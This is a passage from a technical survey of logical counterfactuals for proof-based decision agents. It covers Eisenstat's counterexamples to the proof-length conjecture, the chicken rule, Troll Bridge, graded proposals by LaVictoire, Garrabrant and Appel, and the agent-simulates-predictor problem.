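Garrabrant's reason for not naming a proof system offers a better defence. If we add to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, the code of U() gives a proof of A() = 1 → U() = 10 in a few lines. This is shorter than the roundabout argument for 0, so the comparison now favours 10. We expected 10 because we believe PA is consistent, so this looks like the kind of case he wanted to exclude.

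The defence only moves the problem to a stronger system. Eisenstat had pointed out in his original comment that the construction also works for theories that extend PA. If the payoff depends on the consistency of the stronger system, and the agent searches for proofs in that system, the unwanted conditional comes back. So every proof system of this kind has a counterexample, though a still stronger system would handle it correctly. An agent that relied on the conjecture would need to know which extra axioms to assume in each problem. Patrick LaVictoire's revised conjecture, in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, begins by adding such axioms.

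### Reasoning from an action to its cause

Eisenstat had a further argument that the intuition is right and the conjecture wrong. The proof goes from "the agent took action 1" to "its proof search succeeded", a step Eisenstat called "causally backwards". We think of the search as the cause of the action, but the proof takes the action as given and infers what the search must have found. It then draws conclusions about what PA proves, and finally about whether PA is consistent.

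The inference is valid, as is inferring a storm from a falling barometer. But it doesn't tell us what would happen if the agent took action 1 while everything that led to the choice stayed the same. In fact the search fails and PA is, we believe, consistent. If we hold those facts fixed and change only the action, the code of U() gives 10. Eisenstat compared this to cutting a variable from its causes in a causal graph, and said his example showed that logic lacks a good equivalent.

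The same fault appears in the f(3) example, which needs no Gödelian argument. Under Gallagher's censoring rule, the supposition that d = 19 changed the earlier fact a. It does so under the conjecture too, because d = 19 → a = 18 has a much shorter proof than d = 19 → a ≠ 18. Some people may accept this for two arithmetic facts, but it is harder to accept when d is an agent's decision and a is one of the computations that produced it, because the agent would then choose its action partly to change its own past.

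In the discussion of Jack Gallagher's proposal to use proof length as a clock, Eisenstat described an easily built order that fails in the same way. The agent's decision comes first, all other logical facts follow in any order, and an arrow runs from each fact to every later one. The resulting graph gives good answers wherever proof-based agents do. It fails on his counterexample because, in it, everything that provably follows from the action is an effect of the action.

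An order that gets the example right must put the result of the proof search before the decision. Ordering by proof length does not do this reliably. In the bounded version, "the search fails" and "A() = 2" follow from each other in a few lines, so their shortest proofs have almost the same length, and a detail of notation could determine which comes first.

### Fallenstein's example with the chicken rule

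Benja Fallenstein had found a related problem before Garrabrant made his conjecture, and mentioned it in reply to Eisenstat's comment. It arises from the "chicken rule" (or "playing chicken with the universe"), which makes an agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. If the agent's proof system is sound, it never finds such a proof, because the agent would then take the action and make the proved statement false.

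The rule is meant to prevent spurious proofs like the one in the five-and-ten problem. Without it, an agent might reject an action merely because it could prove that it would not take that action. According to Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order*, this rule, called playing chicken, is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour for a class of simple proof-based agents that know the order of their own proof search.

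Fallenstein's agent has a version of the rule built in. It goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest, checking action 1 before action 2 at each, and takes the first action that it can prove leads to the payoff being checked. If PA proved that the agent does not take action 1, it would also prove that action 1 leads to the highest payoff, so the agent would take action 1.

This agent chooses between two actions. Action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it yields 0. If PA is sound, it never proves that an agent avoids an action that the agent takes. So taking action 1 would yield 10 and seems clearly better, but the agent takes action 2.

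The explanation turns on the statement A() = 1 → □(A() ≠ 1), which I will label C in what follows only for brevity.

Suppose that PA proves C and that the agent takes action 1. From C and the payoff rule, PA proves that action 1 yields 0. But PA easily proves that action 2 yields 5, so the agent's search stops at 5 at the latest. The agent can therefore have chosen action 1 only because PA proves that it yields 10 or proves that it yields 5. PA then proves two different payoffs for action 1, so it proves that the agent does not take it. So if C is provable, C is true. PA can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves C.

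PA therefore proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. PA does not prove the opposite conditional, because the two together would prove that the agent does not take action 1, and the agent would respond to that proof by taking it. So the conjecture again implies that the agent would get 0 from action 1, when 10 seems right.

Fallenstein explained the result in terms of models. A proof-based agent in effect treats each model of PA as a possible world, and judges an action by what happens in all the models where it takes that action. The chicken rule ensures that each action is taken in some model. But this agent takes action 1 only in models where PA "proves" that it doesn't, and the payoff in all of those is 0.

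In the chicken-rule example, nothing warns the agent that its reasoning has gone wrong. PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, which is normally the sign of a well-behaved problem. Fallenstein contrasts this with a world that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it is not. There PA proves no payoff for either action, so the agent has no answer that could mislead it.

### Troll Bridge

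Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* turns Eisenstat's result into a story. A traveller can cross a bridge or take a less pleasant route through the stream. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the traveller crosses for a dumb reason. In the basic version, this means the troll blows up the bridge if the traveller crosses and PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, the stream 0, and the explosion −10. The traveller is an agent that takes the action for which it can prove the highest value.

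Suppose that PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and suppose that the agent crosses. It must have found a proof of some better payoff for crossing, so PA proves two payoffs for crossing and hence that the agent does not cross. But such a proof lets the agent prove the top payoff for crossing, which makes it cross, and PA can verify this as well. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent takes the stream. (A commenter pointed out that Demski's written proof applies Löb's theorem inside a further assumption, which is not valid in general. Arranging the steps as above avoids this.)

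Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would explode, when it ought to be unsure. He doesn't blame it for staying off the bridge, since it cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. The commenter who found the gap in the written proof had first objected that the argument depends on small details of the agent's code, such as what it does when its search finds nothing. Demski answered that one can usually adjust the troll to suit the agent, by having it also punish crossings that result from such a default.

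### Whether the agent controls PA's consistency

One could defend the conjecture against these examples by accepting their conclusions. Perhaps an agent that reasons in PA is right to think that its choice settles whether PA is consistent. A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested that the agent might consistently tell itself that by freely choosing the action it would make PA inconsistent and so earn nothing. The commenter mostly did not believe this, but thought it made the counterfactual slightly more legitimate.

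Eisenstat considered a milder version, in which counterfactuals depend on a state of knowledge. We know that PA is consistent whatever the agent does, so for us action 1 would lead to 10. An agent that reasons in PA cannot prove that PA is consistent, so it might see PA's consistency as something its action decides.

He had two doubts about this. First, his original proof relied on an opaque theorem about self-referential statements, and he wanted to understand the steps before judging whether they were sensible counterfactual reasoning. The simpler proof largely resolves that doubt, and it reveals a backward step that counts against the defence. Second, he thought that if PA lacks the information to determine what action 1 would lead to, it should prove nothing about the payoff. Instead it proves a definite payoff, as if the agent controlled PA's consistency.

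The same dispute continued in the comments on Troll Bridge. One reader thought the agent's reasoning sounds sane in plain English: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski replied with a chess example. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. But she thinks that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she had better not try. Her mistake is to treat the move as evidence about her skill before working out whether it is a good move.

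When questioned, Demski withdrew part of this analogy, accepting that a player with independent evidence that she is playing badly today may reasonably expect more mistakes after a dubious move. He still objected to circular cases, in which the move looks bad only because of the mistakes expected to follow it. He also conceded that the proof-based agent on the bridge might be closer to the sensible player than to the foolish one.

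A different commenter distinguished the position of an observer from that of the agent, which accounts for much of the disagreement. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion, so for the observer the conditional is a good guide. But the agent is deciding whether to step onto the bridge, and the consistency of its logic determines what it does rather than the other way round. This agrees with Eisenstat's diagnosis and suggests that proof length may be a better guide to what an action would reveal than to what it would cause.

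Demski said his verdict on proof-based agents depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for them to think they control PA's consistency. He added that some supporters of such agents find this perfectly reasonable. He considered the case against them stronger when the agent can weigh risks. In his probabilistic version, the agent assigns probability 0 to anything it can refute. It crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing (a form of the chicken rule), and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

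Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to the explosion. Crossing then has a lower expected payoff than the stream, so the agent would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the bridge would explode. By Löb's theorem again, the agent can therefore prove, without the supposition, that crossing leads to the explosion. It refuses to cross however unlikely it thinks a flaw in its logic is, even if the explosion would reduce its payoff by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing would add 10.

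Experience may not help either. Demski also describes an agent that uses a logical inductor, faces the bridge repeatedly, and occasionally acts at random to learn. He reports, without giving the proof, that such an agent may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then start refusing to cross once it finds the Löbian argument.

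## Graded versions of the proof-length idea

Three later proposals replace the proof-length conjecture's yes-or-no answer with a number. Patrick LaVictoire compares proof lengths as a ratio, Scott Garrabrant builds theories at random and counts how often a statement comes out true, and Alex Appel sets prices in an imaginary market for bets on impossible worlds. The original conjecture failed because a short proof could run backwards, from an action to the computation that produced it. A repair might block such proofs or only lengthen them, and a lengthened proof can still be the shortest if the alternatives are longer.

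### LaVictoire's ratio of proof lengths

LaVictoire worked out his version with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a MIRI workshop and published it in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*. Let S be a set of axioms, and let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, or infinity if there is none. He calls d(φ) the distance of φ, and defines its valuation as

ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ)).

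He reads this number as the probability of φ in the world that S describes. The valuation is 1 if S proves φ but not ¬φ, and 0 if S proves ¬φ but not φ. If S proves neither, the formula leaves the valuation undefined, though one could set it to 1/2.

The formula is meant for inconsistent axioms, which prove both φ and ¬φ. In the earlier example, where a = 17 and d = a + 1, suppose a = 18. If proving d = 19 then takes 3 lines and proving d ≠ 19 takes a million, the valuation of d = 19 is 1,000,000/1,000,003, or about 0.999997.

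LaVictoire also adds to the axioms whatever facts we want to keep. In Eisenstat's counterexample to the original conjecture, PA proves that action 1 yields a utility of 0, although the action yields 10 if PA is consistent. LaVictoire starts from PA, the axiom that PA is consistent, and the axiom A() = 1. U() = 10 then has a proof of a few lines from the code of U().

These axioms contradict each other, because the consistency of PA implies that the agent takes action 2. They therefore also prove U() = 0. But as far as LaVictoire could see, that proof has to include a proof of Gödel's second theorem, which makes it much longer. The valuation of U() = 10 is then near 1 and that of U() = 0 is near 0. He said he might have missed a shorter proof, and thought the same approach would work for Fallenstein's chicken-rule example.

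One can still argue backward here, from the action to the inconsistency of PA. That argument is outweighed only because it is long, and its length depends on what one counts as an axiom. A commenter observed that people speed up their reasoning by treating theorems they have proved as new axioms. If Gödel's theorem is added this way, the contradiction is much easier to reach, and the valuation of U() = 10 should fall towards 1/2.

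LaVictoire's revised conjecture uses a sequence of increasingly strong systems. PA+1 is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. According to the conjecture, if N is large enough, the correct counterfactuals of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u" are those in which U() = u has a high valuation given PA+N and A() = a. Because one chooses N after seeing the problem, making the payoff depend on the consistency of a stronger system no longer defeats the proposal.

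The conjecture covers only "modal" agents and universes, whose outputs depend on which statements about provability hold. For these programs, some PA+N settles what the agent and the universe actually do. LaVictoire hoped a more general version might exist.

### Limits of the valuation

LaVictoire was not very confident in the conjecture, and he noted that it describes only an onlooker's counterfactuals, not the agent's. An agent that chose its actions by these valuations would not itself be modal, and he made no claim about how such an agent would behave.

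Valuations are also not quite probabilities. In probability theory, the chance of "φ and θ" plus the chance of "φ and not θ" equals the chance of φ. LaVictoire showed that valuations approximately satisfy this equation if φ, θ or the negation of either has a proof much shorter than the shortest contradiction. In other cases they can be far from satisfying it. Suppose the shortest contradiction takes 600 symbols, φ has a 300-symbol proof, θ has a 200-symbol proof, and these proofs share nothing with each other or with the contradiction.

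| Statement | Shortest proof | Shortest disproof | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 300 | 600 | 0.67 |
| φ and θ | 500 | 600 | 0.55 |
| φ and not θ | 600 | at least 200 | at least 0.25 |

The last two valuations add up to at least 0.80, although the valuation of φ is only 0.67. LaVictoire did not know whether anyone could use this to disprove the conjecture.

A related worry is that two different payoffs might both get high valuations for the same action. A commenter proved that they can't both be much above 2/3. Let D be the length of the shortest contradiction, and suppose it is easy to prove u ≠ u′. Proofs of U() = u and U() = u′ together yield a contradiction, so at least one of them must be about D/2 or longer. The payoff with that proof has a disproof no longer than about D, so its valuation is at most about D/(D + D/2), which is 2/3. A valuation therefore singles out one payoff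 only if it is clearly above 2/3.

The length of the shortest contradiction also limits how extreme valuations can be. They always lie between 1/(D + 2) and (D + 1)/(D + 2), so if D were 3, no statement could score below 0.2 or above 0.8. LaVictoire thought this might be a merit. A mathematician can say a good deal about a world in which Fermat's Last Theorem is false, since the theorem's proof is presumably very long, but hardly anything about a world in which 1 + 1 = 3.

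Naive set theory doesn't fit this pattern. Mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently with its axioms until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in a few lines. Under the valuation, those axioms are nearly useless from the start because the proof of the contradiction is so short. A commenter suggested measuring distance by how long a particular reasoner takes to find a proof, which would reflect how long mathematicians took to find the contradiction. Counterfactuals would then differ between reasoners.

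### Eisenstat's example with an unrelated statement

Eisenstat answered the revised conjecture with another example, which a comment on LaVictoire's post describes. Let X be a statement of arithmetic that has nothing to do with the agent, for instance that the digit of π in some enormous position is even. Assume that neither X nor ¬X has a proof of less than some large length L. The payoffs are:

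- U() = 10 if A() = 1 and X is true.
- U() = 0 if A() = 1 and X is false.
- U() = 5 if A() = 2.

The agent returns 1 if PA has a proof shorter than L of "A() = 1 → U() = 10", and otherwise it returns 2. There is no such proof, because we could turn it into a proof of X that is not much longer. L needs a little slack to allow for the extra length. The agent therefore returns 2 and gets 5.

What would it have got from action 1? Eisenstat adds to PA the axiom A() = 1 and the assumption that PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. The following argument then takes only a few lines:

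1. The agent returns 1.
2. PA therefore has a short proof of "A() = 1 → U() = 10", because the agent returns 1 only if it finds one.
3. PA is sound, so "A() = 1 → U() = 10" is true.
4. U() = 10.

The argument is the same whether X is true or false. But a proof of U() = 0 would also prove ¬X. Eisenstat expected any such proof to be at least comparable in length to L, since X is unrelated to the decision. He offered this as an intuition, because the axioms are inconsistent and so eventually prove ¬X. If he is right, U() = 10 has a valuation near 1.

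Now suppose that the digit is odd. If we hold the digits of π fixed and change only the action, action 1 gives 0. The valuation instead favours 10 and an even digit, as if the agent could choose a digit of π. In the consistency example, the backward argument lost because it was long. Here it is the shortest argument, so a penalty on length favours it.

Eisenstat aimed this example at a stronger version of the conjecture, since LaVictoire had added only consistency, which is a weaker assumption than soundness. For a digit of π, the difference between the two assumptions doesn't matter. PA can prove that if the digit is odd, PA proves that it is, because a finite calculation would show it. PA can also prove that if the agent returns 1, PA proves that it does. So if the agent returned 1 and the digit were odd, PA would prove both U() = 0 and U() = 10 and would be inconsistent. The axiom that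 PA is consistent therefore gives U() = 10 by another short argument.

LaVictoire's conjecture, as he worded it, doesn't strictly cover this case. The agent limits the length of its proofs and its payoff depends on a digit, so neither program is modal in his sense. An update at the top of the post nevertheless says that this version "fails too" and refers readers to Eisenstat.

One commenter defended the valuation. The commenter at first saw nothing wrong with the answer 10, because it comes only from inferring which mathematical facts must have produced the action. The commenter then recognised this as the same reasoning that had broken the original conjecture, and considered replacing every occurrence of the agent's source code in U() with the chosen action and running the result. But this would miss any other program that chooses by checking the same mathematical facts as the agent. Predicting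 what such a program does requires inferring the facts from the agent's action and then applying them to the program. The commenter concluded that a short stretch of backward reasoning is necessary, and kept LaVictoire's conjecture as the best candidate for objective counterfactuals.

The need cited in the defence is real. If a second program runs the same proof search as Eisenstat's agent, many people want its output to change along with the agent's, as they do for the separate predictor P() in Newcomb's problem. But the first step in inferring that program's output is to conclude that the search succeeded, which is also the first step in inferring the digit of π. Both inferences are short, so proof length is no reason to accept one and reject the other.

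### Garrabrant's random theories

Garrabrant's proposal, from July 2015, uses probabilities instead of measuring proofs. In *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* he had described an imagined world as a set of sentences, with each sentence either in the set or not. In such a world, φ and ψ might both be true while "φ and ψ" is false. Garrabrant hoped that probabilities would soften such abrupt breaks, so that statements closely connected to the supposition would follow it, while more distant ones would gradually return to their actual truth values.

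His method adapts an earlier one of Abram Demski's for giving probabilities to mathematical statements. It builds a theory, meaning a set of sentences together with everything they imply. The theory starts with the supposition φ alone. The procedure then draws sentences at random, with shorter ones more likely. A sentence that takes ℓ bits to write down has a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, so each extra bit halves its chance of being drawn. The procedure keeps a sentence if it passes two tests:

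- it is consistent with the set of all true sentences about the natural numbers;
- it is consistent with the theory so far.

The set of all true sentences already decides every question of arithmetic, so only true sentences pass the first test. A false sentence can enter the theory only by following from φ and the truths the procedure has kept. The probability of ψ given φ is the chance that the finished theory implies ψ.

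The supposition only has to be consistent by itself, not with the axioms of arithmetic. Even 7 × 8 = 57 qualifies, because the laws that refute it are not yet in the theory. The procedure may later draw some of those laws and reject the one that would complete a contradiction.

To keep this example run short, we treat a, c and d as bare names, assume ordinary arithmetic from the start, and treat the code of the program that computes d as one more sentence to draw. We suppose that a = 18.

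| Sentence drawn | True? | Consistent with the theory so far? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = a + 1 | yes | yes | keep |
| d = 19 | no | yes | reject |
| c = 9 | yes | yes | keep |
| d = 18 | yes | no | reject |
| a = 17 | yes | no | reject |

The theory now implies d = 19, even though the procedure rejected that sentence when it came up. The unrelated fact c = 9 is unchanged.

A different order of draws could give a different theory. If d = 18 comes up before d = a + 1, the procedure keeps d = 18 and later rejects the program's own code. Suppose only these two sentences matter, and d = a + 1 takes 20 bits while d = 18 takes 22. The sentence d = a + 1 then has four times the weight of d = 18, so it comes up first with probability 4/5. In this simplified case, the probability of d = 19 given a = 18 is also 4/5.

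Garrabrant proved that his procedure always yields a probability distribution over complete theories, which are theories that imply either ψ or ¬ψ for every sentence ψ. The proof has two parts.

The finished theory is consistent. It starts with a consistent sentence, and no step introduces a contradiction. Since any proof uses only finitely many sentences, a contradiction in the finished theory would already have appeared at some finite step.

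The theory is also complete with probability 1. Every sentence has a fixed positive chance of being drawn at each step, so the procedure will almost surely draw any given sentence ψ eventually. When it does, either ψ enters the theory or the theory already implies ¬ψ, and both outcomes settle ψ. Since there are only countably many sentences, with probability 1 the theory settles all of them.

Each run therefore ends in one consistent and complete theory that contains φ. If that theory implies ψ, it also implies exactly one of "ψ and θ" and "ψ and not θ", so their probabilities add up exactly to the probability of ψ. LaVictoire's valuations lack this property.

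Garrabrant did not prove that the probabilities are good counterfactuals. He thought it plausible that true sentences would usually get high probabilities. He also thought that if φ and ψ are both complicated but φ → ψ has a simple proof, the procedure would probably draw the short axioms needed for that proof before it reached ψ. The theory would then already imply ψ. This would preserve the spirit of the proof-length conjecture, but he warned that his intuitions about the procedure might be very wrong.

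He saw another advantage in avoiding proof length, which varies between proof systems that prove the same theorems. Consistency is the same across these systems, so they all give the same probabilities. The choice of notation still matters, because inventing a short symbol for a long sentence makes the procedure more likely to draw that sentence early.

The procedure also allows reasoning from effect to cause. Suppose that d = 19, and let a = 17 take 22 bits, as d = 18 did before. If d = a + 1 comes up before a = 17, the theory implies a = 18, so the supposition has changed the number from which the program computes d. In the simplified case, this has probability 4/5, the same as for reasoning from a to d.

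Garrabrant expected some asymmetry, because a simple proof of φ → ψ should make ψ likely given φ without making φ likely given ψ. But that asymmetry depends on which statement implies the other, so it disappears for a = 18 and d = 19, which imply each other given the code.

The procedure as defined also has to recognise every truth of arithmetic, so no algorithm can carry it out or even approximate it. Garrabrant suggested replacing the set of true sentences with PA, or with a complete theory drawn from some distribution that an algorithm can approximate. Using PA could bring back the payoff of 0 in the consistency example, because "PA is inconsistent" is consistent with PA by Gödel's second theorem and would therefore pass the first test.

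### Appel's market in impossible worlds

Appel returned to proof length and combined it with logical inductors, which set probabilities like prices in a market where traders look for mistakes. An ordinary inductor can give the probability of ψ given φ by dividing the probability of "φ and ψ" by the probability of φ. In *Counterfactual Induction*, Appel argues that this works poorly when φ is false. Inductors learn to give tiny probabilities to recognisable kinds of false statements long before finding disproofs. The conditional probability is then a ratio of two tiny numbers, which traders can distort at very little cost.

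He also thought that people who are asked what a timber shortage in Estonia would do to the price of pencils imagine the shortage and then ask about pencils, rather than estimating two probabilities and dividing. Appel's market therefore has separate prices for each supposition A, which is a finite set of sentences.

He needed a value for each sentence under each supposition, to decide which bets pay. His first candidate compares two disproofs:

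V(φ) = (length of the shortest disproof of A together with φ) / (length of the shortest disproof of A alone).

If A alone takes 1,000 symbols to refute, and A with φ takes 100, then φ has the value 100/1,000, or 0.1. Adding φ makes the contradiction much easier to find, so φ fits badly into the imagined world. If A is consistent but refutes φ, the denominator is infinite and the value is 0, as it should be.

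The formula fails for sentences that have nothing to do with A. If neither φ nor ¬φ helps to refute A, both have the value 1,000/1,000, and the two values add up to 2 instead of 1. A trader could not profit from swings in the price of φ, so nothing would make the price settle. The formula also gives infinity divided by infinity when A is consistent and does not refute φ.

Appel therefore kept the ratio only as an upper limit, with a change to the denominator, and let V be any assignment of values between 0 and 1 that meets five conditions:

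1. V(φ) is at most the length of the shortest disproof of A with φ, divided by the length of the shortest disproof of A with any sentence that follows from A by propositional logic.
2. Two sentences have the same value if A and propositional logic show that they are equivalent.
3. V(φ) + V(¬φ) = 1.
4. The supposition itself has the value 1.
5. V(φ) + V(ψ) is at least V(φ or ψ).

Propositional logic here means reasoning with "and", "or" and "not" alone, without looking inside the basic sentences. Appel also counts proof lengths so that if A with φ takes L symbols to refute and A with ψ takes L′, then A with "φ or ψ" takes at most L + L′. The upper limits for φ and ¬φ therefore always allow values that add up to 1.

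A reader objected that the denominator in the first condition would be tiny if A were inconsistent, because a contradiction would then follow from A and could be chosen as the extra sentence. Appel replied that the extra sentence must follow by propositional logic alone, so the denominator need not be small if refuting A takes more than propositional logic. The reader also noticed that the ratio is at least 1 for anything that follows from A in this way, and suspected that values could exceed 1. But the ratio is only an upper bound, and V never exceeds 1.

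### Values that are not probabilities

Appel gave an example showing that a market of this kind cannot always use ordinary probabilities as its prices. Take four events, exactly one of which happens. Let V give 1/2 to each event and to each statement that one of two or three particular events happens. The opposite of each of these also has value 1/2, so the values of opposites add up to 1. The fifth condition holds too, since 1/2 + 1/2 is at least as large as any value. Appel simply assumed that the first two conditions also hold.

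Four statements have the form "one of these three events happens". Each event appears in three of the statements, so the statements' probabilities add up to 3 under any probability distribution. Their values under V add up to only 4 × 1/2 = 2. If the market uses probabilities as prices, someone can make a guaranteed profit of 1.

*Counterfactual Induction* describes the winner as buying all four statements, but a buyer would pay 3 for shares worth 2 and lose 1. The trader who profits is one who bets against the statements. In the sequel, *Counterfactual Induction Algorithm Sketch Fixpoint Proof*, Appel defines every trade as a bet against a sentence. The bet pays the sentence's price minus its value, which here totals 3 − 2 = 1. Preventing such profits requires allowing the price of "φ or ψ" to be less than the sum of the prices of φ and ψ, even when the two cannot both be true.

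Appel believed that an assignment meeting all five conditions exists for every A that propositional logic alone does not refute. He could show this for the first four conditions but not for the fifth, and invited counterexamples.

In the sequel, Appel assumes that such assignments exist and describes the market. A program searches through proofs and reports how long the disproofs are. At each stage the algorithm combines all the traders into one and looks for prices at which this combined trader cannot gain, whichever permitted assignment of values holds. Appel's main theorem is that such prices exist. His proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for showing that a market has an equilibrium. He left one of the proof's four lemmas for a later post.

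That lemma concerns the property that if φ implies ψ by propositional logic, ψ is worth at least as much as φ. The five conditions already guarantee this, although Appel thought they did not. If φ implies ψ, then "not φ, or ψ" is certain, so it has the value 1. By the fifth condition, V(¬φ) + V(ψ) is at least 1, so V(ψ) is at least 1 − V(¬φ), which is V(φ). The lemma then follows easily. The existence of suitable values is the more serious gap.

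Even if that gap were filled, the theorem would not give each counterfactual a single correct number. Appel told a reader that several sets of prices may be valid at the same stage and that the algorithm sets them afresh each time.

The market relies on proof length, so it also can't show which of two statements depends on the other. A reader asked what happens if there are proofs of both φ → ψ and ψ → φ. Appel answered that if both proofs are short and both statements take long to refute, supposing either one should give the other a high value. This applies to a = 18 and d = 19. If A contains d = 19 and the code d = a + 1, adding a ≠ 18 produces a contradiction within a few lines. Refuting A by itself takes a million steps, so a ≠ 18 has a value near 0 and a = 18 has a value near 1. As in Garrabrant's procedure, the backward inference takes no more steps than the forward one.

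The result for the consistency example is no better than under the original conjecture, unless A includes the consistency of PA. The axioms of PA are consistent with A() = 1 and refute U() = 10, so Appel's first condition gives the payoff of 10 a value of 0. The market can give the intuitive answer only if someone has already decided to hold PA's consistency fixed.

### Removing inferences outright

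A later approach tries to remove unwanted proofs instead of comparing their lengths. In *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, the pseudonymous Bunthut treats all the sentences of a theory as points in a network. A line joins two sentences if a single inference step turns one into the other, so a proof is a path through the network. The lines have no direction because every step in this version of logic is reversible.

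Changing a single sentence has little effect, because the same proofs can use its double negation instead. Bunthut therefore makes a cut, which is a set of sentences chosen so that every proof of the statement in question uses at least one of them. The method replaces sentences in this set with their negations and removes the inferences that would restore the originals. Sentences that can be proved without using the set are on the near side of the cut, and sentences that can't are on the far side.

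With such a cut, the long proof that d is 18 could not contradict the supposition, however much time the reasoner had. Bunthut suggested that this might also explain why logical inductors often give sensible counterfactuals when they run only briefly. They may find the path from the supposition to its consequence before they find the longer path from the axioms to the truth.

But since the lines have no direction, the choice of cut determines what counts as before and after. Bunthut could not say how to find the right set for a given supposition, and thought the answer might require more information about the situation than the supposition contains.

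## Predictors that reach the answer by a stronger logic

Proof length gives each theorem a single time only if everyone measures length in the same theory. If an agent and a predictor use different theories, each may be able to work out what the other does. The standard example is a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", in which extra computing power costs the agent almost a million dollars.

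### Agent simulates predictor

Vladimir Slepnev posted the problem under this name in May 2011. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* quotes a description of it by Gary Drescher. The predictor cannot afford to run the agent step by step, so it relies on general knowledge of how the agent decides and how much it can compute. The agent can run the whole predictor. Events then go as follows:

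1. The agent runs the predictor and learns what it predicted.
2. The agent gives that prediction probability 1. The probability stays at 1 whatever the agent supposes about its own choice, so the agent treats the contents of the second box as settled.
3. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether the second box is full or empty, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can follow this reasoning in outline without running the agent. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves the second box empty.

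The agent gets $1,000. Its simulation correctly showed an empty box. An agent that took only the second box, and whose choice this predictor could foresee, would have got $1,000,000.

The same thing can happen without boxes. Soares and Fallenstein describe another of Slepnev's games, in which a human and a powerful agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The human reasons that the agent will foresee whatever she writes, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this, and its best reply is 1. The human gets $9 and the agent gets only $1, even though the agent is the better predictor.

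### Longer proofs against stronger axioms

Slepnev's formal model of the box problem uses two theories, PA and ZFC. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves everything that PA proves and also proves that PA is sound. The predictor P() searches ZFC proofs up to some length N. It fills the second box if it finds a proof that the agent takes only that box before it finds a proof that the agent takes both. Otherwise, including when it finds neither proof, it leaves the box empty. The agent A() searches all PA proofs, with no limit on length, which requires an oracle. Like Fallenstein's agent, it checks the payoffs from highest to lowest, here from $1,001,000 down to $0.

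P() does only a finite amount of work, so PA can prove what it returns by tracing each step. If P() fills the box, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and the agent takes both. If P() leaves the box empty, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000 and that taking only the second box yields nothing, so the agent again takes both. PA cannot also prove a payoff that would lead the agent to take only the second box, because the agent would act on that proof and make its conclusion false. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it can prove all of this. As in the bounded version of Eisenstat's example, the proof is short because it only has to mention the search limit, so P() finds it and leaves the box empty.

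Demski's *Logical Time* interprets such cases as having two dimensions of logical time. The agent is later in proof length, because it can go through proofs as long as it likes, including the trace of P(). The predictor is later in logical strength, because its axioms let it reach conclusions about the agent that the agent's own axioms do not. Which output comes first therefore depends on what "before" means:

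| Meaning of "before" | What comes first |
|---|---|
| Earlier by the clock on the wall | The prediction |
| One program runs the other | The prediction |
| Shorter proof in PA | The prediction |
| One result is the reason for the other, judged in ZFC | The choice |

The third row holds in an extreme form, because PA has no proof that the agent takes both boxes. If the agent found such a proof, it would take only the second box, as under the chicken rule. On PA's clock, the prediction has a late but definite time, and the choice has none. An agent that reasons in PA has no reason to think the prediction depends on its choice, but anyone who reasons in ZFC can see that P() left the box empty because of a proof about the agent.

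A commenter on the formal model partly defended the agent. PA does not prove that ZFC is consistent, so an agent that trusts only PA has no grounds for trusting the predictor and perhaps ought to take both boxes. The commenter was still worried that PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 0 without also proving A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000. As in Eisenstat's counterexample, the agent gets one definite answer, which would count as correct under the proof-length conjecture.

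If the agent and the predictor exchange theories, the result changes. The agent now searches ZFC proofs up to length N, and the predictor searches all proofs in PA. Because the agent's search is now finite, PA can trace it and prove whichever action the agent takes. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so it has a short proof that the predictor foresees one-boxing exactly when the agent takes one box. The agent can therefore prove that taking only the second box yields $1,000,000. It finds no proof of a larger payoff, because no action would yield one, so it takes only the second box and gets the million. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* calls this case "agent trusts predictor". Here too, each side is later than the other in one dimension, the agent in axioms and the predictor in length of search. The agent does well because its stronger axioms let it prove that the prediction will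 match its choice.

Allowing proofs of any length does not make up for the missing axioms. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, replaces PA in both cases with PA+Π₁, which adds every true statement of the form "all numbers n have property Q", where a finite calculation can check Q for each n. An agent with these axioms can in effect learn whether any program halts, but it still takes both boxes when the predictor uses ZFC, and gets only $1,000.

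This version also weakens the commenter's defence. The consistency of ZFC is a statement of the added form, namely that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the agent has that fact as an axiom and still takes both boxes. The agent has no guarantee that what ZFC proves about its choice is true, which requires more than consistency.

### How much a new axiom can shorten a proof

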